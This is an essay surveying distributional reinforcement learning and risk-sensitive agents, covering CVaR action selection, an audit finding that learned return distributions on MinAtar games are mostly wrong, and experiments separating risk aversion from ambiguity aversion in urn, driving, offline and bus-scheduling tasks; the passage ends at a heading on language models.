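An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent estimates the mean return of each action in each state. After every step, it moves its estimate towards the reward it has just received plus its discounted estimate for the next state. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, put distributions in place of the means:

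$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}R+\gamma Z(S',A').$$

Here R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, S′ and A′ are the next state and action, and the D means that the two sides have the same distribution. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the return is 0 or 10 with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, the update discounts these returns to 0 and 9 and adds 1, so the action's return is 1 or 10. The agent never sees the true distribution for the next state, so it learns each prediction from other predictions, which is called bootstrapping.

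A network needs a fixed format for its distributions. Bellemare and colleagues' C51 algorithm uses 51 fixed returns called atoms, spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10, and learns a probability for each. Most updates produce returns that fall between two atoms, so the algorithm splits their probability between those two atoms. A guaranteed return of 1 becomes an even chance of 0.8 or 1.2. The mean stays the same, but the distribution now has spread that the environment's returns don't have.

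QR-DQN, from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017), does the reverse, fixing the probabilities and learning the returns. With ten outputs, each one stands for a tenth of the distribution. When the network is trained on the 10% quantile, an error counts nine times as much if the return is below the prediction as if it is above, so the total penalty is lowest when a tenth of returns fall below the prediction. An implicit quantile network (IQN) takes any probability level between 0 and 1 as an input and outputs the matching quantile. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues introduced it in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), partly because it makes risk-averse choices easy.

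CVaR is the average of the quantiles at probability levels below α. With ten quantiles and α = 0.2, the agent averages the lowest two. An IQN agent draws probability levels at random between 0 and α instead of between 0 and 1.

These algorithms became popular because they raised scores on Atari video games even when the agent chose actions by the mean. C51 averaged 701% of a human score, compared with 228% for DQN, the earlier agent it extended. High scores are therefore weak evidence that the learned spread is accurate. Dabney and colleagues also tried risk-averse versions of IQN on six games. These did better than the ordinary version on two games, but CVaR at α = 0.1 did somewhat worse on two others. The scores were averages, and one explanation they offered for the improvements was that caution might just be a good rule of thumb for staying alive.

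There were early signs that the spread might not be real. Bellemare and colleagues emphasised that a return distribution describes "intrinsic randomness" in the agent's interactions and not uncertainty about the environment. That is true of the exact distribution. But the Atari games they used were deterministic, and C51 often learned something close to a bell curve anyway, which they put down to the way the algorithm rounds returns to atoms. (In Pong, some of the spread had a real source, because the timing of rewards depended on information hidden from the agent.)

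They also proved that the learned distribution may never settle, even when its mean does. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0 and another gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. An agent that chooses by the mean is indifferent, so if its rule for breaking ties keeps switching between the actions, its predicted distribution for the preceding state keeps switching too. The mean stays at 0, so this does not harm an agent that uses only the mean.

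### Choosing by CVaR at every step

The usual way to make a distributional agent risk-averse is to compute the CVaR of each action's learned return distribution in every state, at a fixed α, and take the action with the highest CVaR. Training then uses the returns that follow from those choices. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that this method does not, in general, find the best policy for either static or nested CVaR.

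Their proof uses two small counterexamples. With α = 0.4, suppose an agent chooses between a certain payoff of 1 and a coin game. Heads pays 10 and ends the game, while tails leads to another toss for 10 or nothing. The chance of getting nothing is 25%, so the worst 40% of outcomes consists of that 25% and another 15% that pays 10, which makes the CVaR 3.75. An agent using the usual method therefore plays the game. An agent using nested CVaR would assume it loses both tosses, value the game at 0 and take the certain 1.

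Now suppose the agent must play the first toss, and can take the sure 1 in place of the second toss only after tails. Before the first toss, the plan to toss again after tails still has a CVaR of 3.75, and the plan to take the 1 has a CVaR of 1. After tails, however, the usual method compares a CVaR of 0 for the second toss with 1 for the sure payoff and takes the 1, so its static CVaR is 1 when 3.75 was available.

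This is essentially the inconsistent agent that recalculates CVaR partway through a run, except that its forecasts already include its own later choices. It follows its plan, but that plan can be much worse than the best one.

Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) treated the method as an approximation in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*. They noted that the best CVaR policy can depend on the reward so far, but used a simpler policy that usually did well in their experiments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes sampling the quantiles unevenly as a way to get policies that maximise the chosen risk measure, but such policies don't generally maximise it over a whole run.

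Lim and Malik's repair keeps the original target, as Bäuerle and Ott's method does, and estimates the expected shortfall from the learned distributions. They tested it on a chain of three decisions, each between a payoff with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 and a safer one with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Random variation partly cancels out over three steps, so choosing the safer payoff at every step is best only when α is below about 0.6. The usual method chooses the safer payoff at the last step whenever α is below about 0.8, because it ignores the earlier steps. The repaired method had a higher CVaR than the usual method at every α tested.

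In the Atari game Asterix, with α = 0.25 and three training runs, the usual method did worse than an agent that ignored risk, on both CVaR and the mean. The repaired method did better than both on CVaR. However, it stores only one distribution for each action in each state, so its guarantees cover only problems where the best policy doesn't depend on the reward so far. Even for those problems, Lim and Malik couldn't prove that training converges. The budget method from Muni and colleagues isn't restricted to such problems.

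### Checking the predictions against the game

A correct rule for choosing actions helps little if the learned distribution is wrong. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, July 2026) tested the accuracy of learned distributions by restarting games from saved states. The test covered QR-DQN, C51 and IQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. It used five training runs of QR-DQN and three each of C51 and IQN for each of three games (Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix), or 33 runs in total.

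For each trained agent, Prasad collected 2,000 game states and looked at the two actions with the highest predicted means. The aim was to find states where the network predicted a trade-off between them, so that a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one might choose differently. The measure of a trade-off is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\theta_i(a_1)-\theta_i(a_2)|-|\mu_1-\mu_2| ,$$

where θ_i(a) is the i-th of N predicted quantiles for action a, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the two means.

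If one action pays 4 for certain and another pays 10 or nothing on a fair coin toss, their quantiles differ by 4 and 6, which average 5. Their means differ by 1, so Δ is 4. If the coin toss paid 10 or 5 instead, the quantiles would differ by 6 and 1, which average 3.5, and the means would also differ by 3.5. Δ would then be zero, because both outcomes of the toss pay more than 4 and no level of CVaR would favour the certain payment. Prasad proves that Δ is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile.

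Prasad ranked the states by Δ and picked 49 per agent, favoring those near the top. From each state, Prasad ran the game 2,000 times for each of the two actions, with the agent playing normally after the first move. The returns give a close estimate of the true distributions. A predicted trade-off counts as refuted if it exceeds the 97.5th percentile of the trade-offs found by resampling the real returns. It counts as confirmed if the real returns show a larger trade-off than chance alone would produce, after correcting for multiple tests. Small predicted trade-offs are often neither confirmed nor refuted.

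The percentages here are the shares of predicted trade-offs that the test refuted among the top 2% of each ranking.

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix | Confirmed, all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% | 0 of 735 |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% | 0 of 441 |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% | 0 of 441 |

In the rest of the ranking, the test refuted between 5% and 20% of predictions. The clearest failures came from Breakout states where the agent had already lost the ball. In these states, all 2,000 futures gave the same return, yet the network predicted a trade-off between the two actions, as large as 0.44 in one case. These states made up a fifth of QR-DQN's top predictions in Breakout.

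To check that the test could confirm real trade-offs, Prasad built a game with known risks, a corridor of ten steps. At each step the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a fair coin flip that gives 0.5 plus or minus an amount the agent can see. The test confirmed 143 of the 147 trade-offs that QR-DQN predicted, and the other four were in states where the amount was zero. In a version with much smaller gambles, it confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs at every size, down to an amount of 0.05. The correlation between predicted and real trade-offs was 0.92 in the original version and 0.89 in the version with smaller gambles, compared with roughly zero in the MinAtar games.

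So the test works, and a quantile network can learn real risk in at least some settings. But the corridor is an easy case because the gamble's reward comes immediately. The randomness appears directly in the reward, so the network doesn't have to pass it back through a long chain of predictions. That may be why the network does so much better there, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

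Prasad's first two attempts at the audit gave wrong answers. In one, copying the game also copied its random-number generator, so all the supposedly random futures were identical and every predicted risk looked false. In the other, 200 restarts per action were too few, and a fixed threshold counted two thirds of the predictions as confirmed because of sampling noise. Anyone who repeats this kind of test should probably check for both problems.

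### How much the refutations show

The refutation rates sound worse than they are in one respect, because Prasad ranked states by the size of the predicted trade-off, which selects the largest errors as well as the largest risks. When Prasad randomly shuffled the predictions among the states of each run, the test refuted 81% of the top QR-DQN predictions, against 79% of the real ones. Prasad reads this as evidence that the networks assign their strongest predictions to states no better than chance would.

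I think the games explain part of that result. They contain almost no real trade-offs between the top two actions that are big enough to detect. Any large prediction is therefore wrong, and no network's predictions could correlate strongly with a quantity that hardly varies. The networks still predict sizeable risks where there are none, but how well they would rank real risks in a more dangerous game is still unknown.

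A more practical test is whether the predictions lead to safer choices. Prasad took the states near the top of the ranking in which the two actions clearly differed in true CVaR. The table gives the share of these states in which each rule picked the action with the better true CVaR at α = 0.1.

| Game | QR-DQN, by CVaR | QR-DQN, by mean | C51, by CVaR | C51, by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81% | 44% | 65% | 71% |
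| Seaquest | 34% | 63% | 28% | 56% |
| Asterix | 52% | 48% | 36% | 57% |

In Breakout, QR-DQN's estimate of CVaR was useful for choosing the safer action. In Seaquest, following it was worse than choosing at random, and the average loss in CVaR was about twice that from ignoring risk. IQN's estimate also helped in Breakout, but in Asterix using it led to the safer action only 47% of the time, compared with 73% when choosing by the mean. Each figure in the table comes from between 14 and 35 states, so the percentages are rough. Prasad found no way for a user to tell whether the advice was good or bad without restarting the game.

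Across the 33 runs, an agent's score also had almost no relation to its refutation rate. Different training runs of the same agent on the same game produced different false predictions. The other runs typically reproduced only about 4% of the size of one run's top prediction, whereas a real feature of the game should show up in all of them.

### Attempts at repair

One of the three remedies Prasad tried was to train QR-DQN to choose by CVaR at α = 0.25 from the start, so that the lower tail affected learning. The test refuted 88–98% of this version's top predictions and confirmed none.

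Another approach was to average the quantiles of five networks trained on the same stored experience. Refutations fell from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. The test confirmed eight predictions in Breakout and still none in the other two games. Averaging evidently removes some of the error, but not enough to make the top predictions usable.

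The last remedy was recalibration, which rescales the predicted trade-offs to fit the measured ones without changing their order. This worked well in the corridor. In the MinAtar games, it reduced the refutations only by shrinking the top predictions to 12–22% of their original size, and they then no longer identified any real trade-off. Prasad concludes that the learned spread contains no usable information about the true risk. That seems a little too strong because QR-DQN chose well in Breakout, although its choices depend on the predicted means as well as the shape of the distributions.

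When Prasad trained the same kind of network directly on the true distributions, it could fit them. The errors therefore seem to come from how the networks learn, and the most likely cause is bootstrapping from the predictions of a policy that keeps changing. C51, QR-DQN and IQN all bootstrap this way. They differ mainly in how they represent the distribution, but all three made the same kind of false prediction, so the representation doesn't seem to matter much.

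This is one study by one author, and it used small games with few naturally risky choices. Prasad also audited two ready-made QR-DQN agents for full-size Atari games. The test refuted all 14 of the top predictions in Breakout but only 2 of 14 in Seaquest. Those agents had trained without added randomness, so their spread could hardly have reflected such randomness. A full-size agent trained in a noisy game would be a better test. Replication should be easy, since the MinAtar experiments cost less than $9 of computing time and the code is public.

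### Noise and error in one network

In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019) explained why a single quantile network can't reliably measure randomness in the environment. The spread of its quantiles should reflect that randomness when there is plenty of data, but when there is little, errors in estimating the quantiles also widen or narrow the spread. The network's output doesn't show how much of the spread comes from randomness and how much from these errors.

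Their solution is to compare several networks that all fit the data but differ in their parameters. Let y_i be the prediction for quantile i and θ the parameters of a network. The total variance over quantiles and networks splits exactly into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\theta,i}(y_i)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_\theta(y_i)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[y_i]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} .$$

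The epistemic part is how much the networks disagree about each quantile, and the aleatoric part is the spread that remains after averaging their estimates.

The two levers show how this works in the ideal case. Suppose each network predicts two quantiles. For lever A, which pays +10 or −10 on a fresh coin toss, every network has learned −10 and +10. Their predictions are identical, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 100. For lever B, which always pays the same unknown amount, half the networks predict +10 for both quantiles and half predict −10 for both. Each quantile has a variance of 100 across networks, so the epistemic part is 100. Both quantiles average 0, so the aleatoric part is 0.

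Errors also inflate the apparent noise. For example, one network might predict −14 and +14 for lever A while another predicts −6 and +6. Their average predictions, −10 and +10, are correct and have a variance of 100. But the networks' individual variances are 196 and 36, which average 116, because the disagreement between the networks adds 16. Clements and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the variance of a single network is a biased estimate of the aleatoric part. They also show that two networks are enough for an unbiased estimate, using the covariance between their quantiles, since errors that the networks don't share cancel out on average.

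One test used a small grid with a cliff. The route along the edge has a mean return of 4.8, but a gust of wind can knock the agent off, while the safe route always returns 4. Two risk-averse agents learned to take the safe route. The agent that used the covariance fell off less often during training than the one that used a single network's variance. The single-network agent overestimated the noise and took longer to find the safe route.

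This agent subtracts a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty but treats epistemic uncertainty as a reason to explore. It would tend to avoid lever A and try lever B, the opposite of a maxmin agent. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't determine which one the agent should avoid. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) had already proposed a criterion that penalises both, with one component for noise and another for possible errors in the model, much like the two parameters in Hashidate's theory.

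The decomposition is exact, but it measures epistemic uncertainty well only if the networks differ where the data leave the answer open. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, point out that if all the networks start out the same, or learn along the same path, they agree and the epistemic part is zero however wrong they are. To catch such errors, the researchers add the distance between the average prediction and the training target. But in bootstrapping, the target comes from the network's own predictions, so an error in those can go unnoticed.

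Averaging the five networks may have helped so little on Seaquest in Prasad's audit because they had learned from the same experience and shared the same errors. The audit didn't test whether disagreement between networks could serve as a warning. The large differences between separate training runs suggest that it might, but this would require training the agent several times.

### What the agent is being cautious about

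A designer who applies CVaR to a learned return distribution wants a risk-averse agent. If that distribution's spread comes largely from the network's own error, the agent is responding to something closer to its ignorance, and the designer hasn't chosen how strong that response should be. In the MinAtar games, an agent could give up average return to avoid low returns that its network predicted in error.

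The audit gives no reason to expect that this also happens to make the agent ambiguity-averse, or careful where it knows little. Caution due to uncertainty about models should fade as data come in, and Carrasco-Davis and colleagues expect the variance of a learned distribution to converge on the real noise. In Prasad's Breakout runs, the refutation rate for top predictions was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, even though the agents' scores had nearly doubled, and the predicted trade-offs at the top of the ranking had grown.

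The error can also make an agent less careful. It can narrow a distribution as easily as widen it, or make the more dangerous of two actions look safer, as happened in Seaquest. So when a CVaR agent rejects an action, an operator can't tell whether the action was risky, or whether the agent had too little data about it, without running the action many times.

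## Experiments that separate the two

To find out whether an agent is responding to risk or ambiguity, some researchers build agents that are cautious about only one of them, or measure the two separately, and then compare what the agents do.

### Four pairs of boxes

Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the two attitudes directly, first in a thought experiment and then with trained agents. In the thought experiment, an agent chooses between two boxes of ten marbles and receives the payoff of one marble drawn at random from the chosen box. There are four pairs of boxes. In pair a, both boxes have known contents and the same variance, but the left one averages −0.4 and the right one +0.4. In the other pairs, the left box always pays 0. The right box in pair b has known contents, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In pair c, it holds ten blue marbles whose payoffs the agent doesn't know. In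 pair d, it holds six of these blue marbles and four marbles with known payoffs.

| Agent | Pair a | Pair b | Pair c | Pair d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff, no prior | Right | Indifferent | Undefined | Undefined |
| Risk-averse, no prior | Right | Left | Undefined | Undefined |
| Expected payoff, with a prior | Right | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Risk-averse, with a prior | Right | Left | Left | Left |
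| Ambiguity-averse | Right | Indifferent | Left | Left |

The ambiguity-averse agent chooses differently from every other agent in at least one pair. The most similar agent is the risk-averse agent with a prior, which also refuses both boxes with blue marbles. The two differ only in pair b, which contains nothing unfamiliar. A test for ambiguity aversion therefore has to include a gamble with known odds, to check that the agent doesn't mind ordinary risk.

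### Two changes to training

The agents were neural networks with memory, trained on many versions of a task. Earlier work had shown that this kind of training produces an agent that acts like a Bayesian whose prior matches the mix of training tasks. Such an agent is neutral towards both risk and ambiguity. Grau-Moya and colleagues made one change to the training to alter the agents' attitude to risk and another to alter their attitude to ambiguity.

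To produce risk aversion, they made the environment work against the agent's expectations. If T(o|a) is the normal probability of outcome o after action a, the altered probability is

$$\rho(o\mid a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,T(o\mid a)\,e^{\beta\hat V(o)},$$

where V̂(o) is the agent's own current estimate of the outcome's value and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. A negative β makes the outcomes that the agent rates poorly more common. Take a box with five red marbles worth −1 and five green ones worth +1. At β = −1, the chance of drawing red rises from 50% to 88%, and the average payoff falls from 0 to −0.76. An agent that learns to maximise its average payoff in such a world will act as if it dislikes variance when it returns to the normal one. This is the same tilt that the adversary applies in Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences, except that here the adversary pays no penalty for it.

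The ambiguity experiment used an ensemble of twenty networks, each trained separately to value urns of white, green and red marbles, worth 0, +1 and −1. Another network then made the choices. Its only inputs were the average of the ensemble's value estimates for each urn and how much those estimates differed. This network was trained on urns that also held blue marbles, which were absent from the ensemble's training. The final test used yellow marbles, which were new to all of the networks.

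In the tests, five agents per condition chose between an urn of white marbles and a mixed urn, over all 66 possible mixtures. With β = −1, the agents usually chose the white urn, and they took more risks as β rose. In the ambiguity experiment, the ensemble disagreed more as the number of yellow marbles increased. The agent avoided urns with many yellow marbles if blue marbles had given a reward of −1 in training, and sought them out if the reward had been +1 or +2. The same patterns appeared when the agents had to learn the urns' contents by drawing from them over 20 turns.

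The ambiguity result also held in a small grid world, where an agent walked around a room collecting marbles for 80 steps. Agents whose training had rewarded blue marbles picked up more of a new grey kind, while still avoiding red ones. Agents whose training had penalised blue marbles left more grey ones behind. They also collected slightly fewer green marbles, because avoiding both red and grey ones restricted their movements.

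Designers can therefore train an agent's attitudes to risk and ambiguity separately, and the same ability to notice novelty can make an agent cautious or bold. Uncertainty estimates alone may not make an agent careful. An agent trained in environments where trying new things is usually rewarded may learn to seek them out, even if its designers didn't intend that.

Whether the cautious agent is ambiguity-averse in the maxmin sense is less clear. A Bayesian who had learned from the blue marbles that unfamiliar colours carried a penalty of 1 would make the same choices. Ellsberg's method would separate these explanations by having the agent bet on yellow in one round and against it in the next. The trained agent might well refuse both bets, since it responds to disagreement rather than colour, but Grau-Moya and colleagues didn't run this test or show the risk-averse agents an unfamiliar colour.

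### Guarding against luck alone

Rigter and colleagues compared their Bayes-adaptive agent with two others. Their agent applies CVaR to bad luck and unfavourable models together. The second agent applied CVaR within a single model, the average of all the models under the prior, so it guarded only against bad luck. The third maximised the mean return.

In the betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. It doesn't know its chance of winning a round, which averages 10/11 under the prior. Most of the prior's weight is on games that the agent nearly always wins, but a little is on games that it nearly always loses. Losing once therefore raises the chance of losing the next round from 9% to 55%. The probability of losing the first two rounds is 5% under the prior, but only 0.8% under the average model, in which rounds are independent.

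In the driving task, a car crosses a grid of roads whose speeds it has to learn. A stretch of highway takes about 4 units of time on average but sometimes takes 18, while a lane takes about 7 and never more than 8. After one slow stretch of highway, the chance that the next will be slow rises from 17% to 41%. The return is 80 for arriving, minus the time taken.

The table gives results over 2,000 runs of each task, with a new environment drawn from the prior for every run.

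| Task | Agent | CVaR, α = 0.03 | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | Luck and models, α = 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Betting | Luck only, α = 0.03 | 0.00 | 10.45 | 15.72 |
| Betting | Luck and models, α = 0.2 | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| Betting | Luck only, α = 0.2 | 0.00 | 19.33 | 39.86 |
| Betting | Neutral | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 |
| Driving | Luck and models, α = 0.03 | 23.51 | 25.41 | 29.56 |
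| Driving | Luck only, α = 0.03 | 20.65 | 26.11 | 30.13 |
| Driving | Luck and models, α = 0.2 | 18.91 | 27.76 | 38.33 |
| Driving | Luck only, α = 0.2 | 4.20 | 20.42 | 36.64 |
| Driving | Neutral | 5.56 | 21.46 | 50.16 |

At α = 0.03, the agent that guarded against both hardly ever bet and kept its 10 units. The agent that guarded only against luck also aimed to protect the worst 3% of runs, but it lost everything in them because its model underestimated the probability of a losing streak by a factor of about six. In the driving task at α = 0.2, guarding only against luck did not improve CVaR over the neutral agent's and gave a much lower mean.

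However, the agent that guarded only against luck had a second handicap, because it planned with the average model throughout while the other two updated their beliefs during each run. Some of the gap may therefore come from learning rather than caution. The algorithm behind the Bayes-adaptive agent inherits the flaw that Hau and colleagues found, but these scores come from actual runs, so the flaw can't have inflated them. A bigger limitation is that every test environment was drawn from the agent's own prior, so the agent had exactly the right probabilities for the environments it might face, which no designer can arrange in deployment.

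### Guarding against models alone

Rigter and colleagues didn't include an agent that was cautious only about models. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis had built one two years earlier. For a return R, a model μ and a belief ξ over models, the two kinds of agent maximise

$$\int \mathbb{E}_\mu[U(R)]\,d\xi(\mu)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\int U\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\big)\,d\xi(\mu).$$

Here U is a utility function. The first agent is cautious about chance outcomes within each model, while the second is cautious only about which model is true. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis think the second is better suited to a task like driving, because the systems involved are nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information.

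A test of the second kind used a grid where falling into water carried a penalty of 10 and ended the run. Over about 100 experiments, the risk-averse agent behaved almost exactly like the neutral one, with only a slight difference in the number of falls. The risk-seeking agent explored too much and lost more reward. Because the grid provided steady data, the similarity between the risk-averse and neutral agents fits the theory that caution about models fades as the agent learns.

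In Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's other task, choosing when to buy a financial option, the agent with β = −0.001 was overly cautious, while agents with β = −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like the neutral one. In theory, a β closer to zero means less caution, so the agent with β = −0.001 should have been the least cautious of the three. Training noise probably affected the agents' behavior more than β did. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested only ambiguity-averse agents, so their results can't be compared with those of a risk-averse version.

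### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning provides a better comparison. An offline agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and can't try anything itself, which suits fields such as medicine where experiments are dangerous. The main difficulty is that learned values are least reliable for actions that the data barely cover. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick an overestimate, and it can't discover the mistake by testing the action. Most methods therefore make the agent pessimistic about poorly covered actions. Ambiguity aversion lowers the agent's average payoff in Ellsberg's urn, but here it can raise the average by steering the agent away from actions it has overestimated.

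In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) used risk aversion to produce this pessimism. Their method, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state. It draws a batch of predictions from the whole ensemble and has the policy practise on the worst of them. If σ_A is the noise within each model and σ_E is the disagreement between models, then in a simplified case the agent's penalty is proportional to

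$$\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

The agent receives the same penalty for noise of 3 with disagreement of 4 as for noise of 5 with no disagreement, so it doesn't need to tell noise and disagreement apart.

Rigter and colleagues then removed parts of the method. With a single model instead of the ensemble, the agent is still cautious about chance outcomes but has no disagreement between models to respond to. If the ensemble stays but the preference for bad predictions is removed, the agent isn't cautious at all. They also compared 1R2R with RAMBO, an earlier algorithm that Rigter describes as solving a robust MDP using a fixed dataset. RAMBO covers the remaining combination, since it is cautious about models but neutral towards chance outcomes.

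One task was to convert currency at a random exchange rate before a deadline. The other was to choose drug doses for a simulated HIV patient, using drugs whose effectiveness varied at random. CVaR is at α = 0.1, and higher scores are better.

| Caution about | Currency, CVaR | Currency, mean | HIV, CVaR | HIV, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| Outcomes only (single model) | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
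| Models only (RAMBO) | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| Both (1R2R) | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |

In the currency task, caution about outcomes accounts for nearly all of the improvement in CVaR, but it lowers the average score by about 20 points. Caution about models makes almost no difference. The data came from an agent that acted at random, so they probably covered the options well, and the danger came from the exchange rate itself.

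The results on the HIV task were nearly the reverse. Caution only about models came close to the full method and raised both the mean and the CVaR. It also made training more consistent. Across five training runs, the standard deviation of the CVaR score was 0.5 for 1R2R and 1.8 for RAMBO, compared with 12.4 for the single model and 21.9 for the agent with no caution.

This is probably the clearest evidence that the two kinds of caution protect against different things, though it covers only two simulated tasks. RAMBO is also a separate algorithm and may differ from 1R2R in other ways that matter. Rigter and colleagues tuned the methods by testing them in the task environment itself, which someone with only a dataset of patients couldn't do.

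Their results on simulated robots were less clear. These robots move without randomness, so only uncertainty about models should matter. On one dataset for a hopping robot, switching from the ensemble to a single model reduced the average score from 81.6 to 45.8, as expected. But the version with no caution scored 88.6, and all three scores varied widely between training runs. On data from random actions, the single-model version and the version with no caution each broke down during training in at least one run for two of the three robots.

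One combined form of caution did not always beat two separate ones in the experiments by Rigter and colleagues. CODAC, an earlier method, uses one technique against poor data coverage and another, based on learned return distributions, against bad luck. It had the best CVaR in the currency task, at 67.6, but only 26.7 in the HIV task. Rigter and colleagues suggest that return distributions may be hard to learn from fixed, very noisy data. This is consistent with the errors Prasad found.

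### Pessimism over sets of values

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) examines what shape the ambiguity set should have. The standard method, SAC-N, trains many networks to estimate the value of each action and uses the lowest estimate for each action. Suppose one network estimates the values of two actions as 10 and 0, and another estimates them as 0 and 10. SAC-N rates both actions, and any mixture of them, at 0. But choosing between them by a coin toss is worth 5 according to either network.

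SAC-N misses this hedge because it picks the worst case for each action separately, even when no network predicts that combination. Rectangular sets make agents overcautious in the same way. Chenreddy and Delage instead take the worst case over sets of action values that are plausible together, given the networks' estimates. One version uses an ellipsoid that covers 90% of the estimates and ignores the outliers. They observed that policies trained with SAC-N settled on single actions too early, while the other sets allowed more mixing of actions.

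The shape mattered most when data were scarce. In a simulated moon landing with 1,000 recorded steps, SAC-N scored 69 and the ellipsoid scored 97. A well-trained ordinary agent scores roughly 100. With 100,000 steps, the scores were 98 and 104. On RiverSwim, a small standard test, the scores were 47 and 60 with the smallest dataset, and 99 and 100 with the largest. The theorems predict that the effect of caution about models fades in this way as data increase.

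More data don't always help, however, because what gets recorded depends on the policy used to collect it. Chenreddy and Delage give the example of an operator who replaces a machine early to avoid breakdowns. The operator's records will contain almost no information about old machines, however long they run. An agent that learns from a cautious agent's data can therefore remain ignorant of the situations the cautious agent avoided. To study this, they trained bold, neutral and cautious agents to produce the data. Agents that learned from the cautious data did slightly worse in some tasks, such as pole balancing, where they scored 92 instead of 95, but these gaps were small compared with the variation in scores.

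All of these scores are average returns. Chenreddy and Delage leave risk-averse objectives to future work, so their experiments can't show whether caution about models also protects an agent from bad luck.

### A driving agent that measures both

Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, used both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to decide when a car learning to drive should ask for help. The car had to cross junctions without traffic lights in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its network had several output heads, each predicting the distribution of returns. Disagreement between the heads measured epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty was measured as the spread in the lower tail of the heads' averaged predictions for the action the car was about to take.

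When either number was high compared with its recent values, a rule-based expert took over the driving for five steps. The agent then had to drive alone for at least five steps. The expert could control the car for up to half of training and did not drive in the tests.

With traffic at 75% of the maximum, the success rate rose from 67% for an ordinary IQN agent to 74%, and at full density it rose from 55% to 61%. The standard deviations were between 3 and 7 percentage points. The agent did no better than the ordinary one when the expert took over for only one step at a time. When the expert could drive for up to 75% of training, success at the two traffic levels fell to 64% and 47% respectively, below the ordinary agent's rates.

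Abouelazm and colleagues varied the timing, the amount of help and the formula for epistemic uncertainty, but they never switched off either of the two triggers, so their results don't show whether help benefited the agent in unfamiliar situations, in dangerous ones, or in both. After training, they did test the aleatoric signal alone, by stopping the car whenever the signal was unusually high. Success in the lighter traffic rose from 74% to 76%, which is well within the variation between runs.

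The triggers also have a weakness as safety devices. They compare uncertainty with its recent level, so they detect moments that are unusual for the agent. A car that had been very uncertain for a long time would not ask for more help than one that had been slightly uncertain.

### When disagreement misleads

All of these experiments except the two studies from 2019 and 2021 use disagreement between networks to detect ignorance. This method can fail because networks may disagree about something the agent knows well or agree on something false.

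Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, found a case where pessimism over an ensemble reduced reward. Their agent decides how long buses should wait at stops. Passenger arrivals and travel speeds stay random even in situations the agent has seen many times. They trained ten networks to estimate values and compared two ways of combining the estimates for the next state, the minimum and the mean. Using the minimum made the agent underestimate its returns by an average of 673. With the mean, it overestimated them by an average of 16 and earned more reward in all three training runs.

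One explanation is that noise kept the networks disagreeing, and the agent treated this disagreement as a reason for pessimism that further learning could never remove. Zhang and colleagues attribute the underestimation only to taking the minimum, and say that the experiment doesn't identify which part of the disagreement is epistemic. They also included a separate term, based on the size of the network's weights, as a stand-in for sensitivity to noise, but the version with this term did worse than the version without it in every run.

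The analysis also covers the opposite failure, in which the networks all make the same mistake. The minimum of several estimates equals their mean minus an amount that depends on how far apart they are. When all the networks agree, that amount is zero, so the agent isn't cautious at all, even if their shared estimate is wrong.

The urn experiments couldn't reveal this problem because the novelty was easy to detect. Each colour had its own input to the networks, and the input for yellow had never been active in training. The networks' responses to it presumably depended on their random starting weights, so they were almost bound to disagree. A green marble with a reward of −1,000 would give all twenty networks the same input as the green marbles in training, whose reward was always +1. They would all predict a positive reward, and even the agent trained to avoid the unfamiliar would choose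 the marble.

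## Language models: measured attitudes and trained risk aversion

Designers built a chosen kind of caution into the agents in these experiments, but nobody sets a risk level or an ambiguity set for a language model. The model's attitude to uncertainty, if it has one, comes from the text it learned from and from later training, so researchers look for it by offering the model gambles and recording its answers.

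### Stated odds and unknown odds

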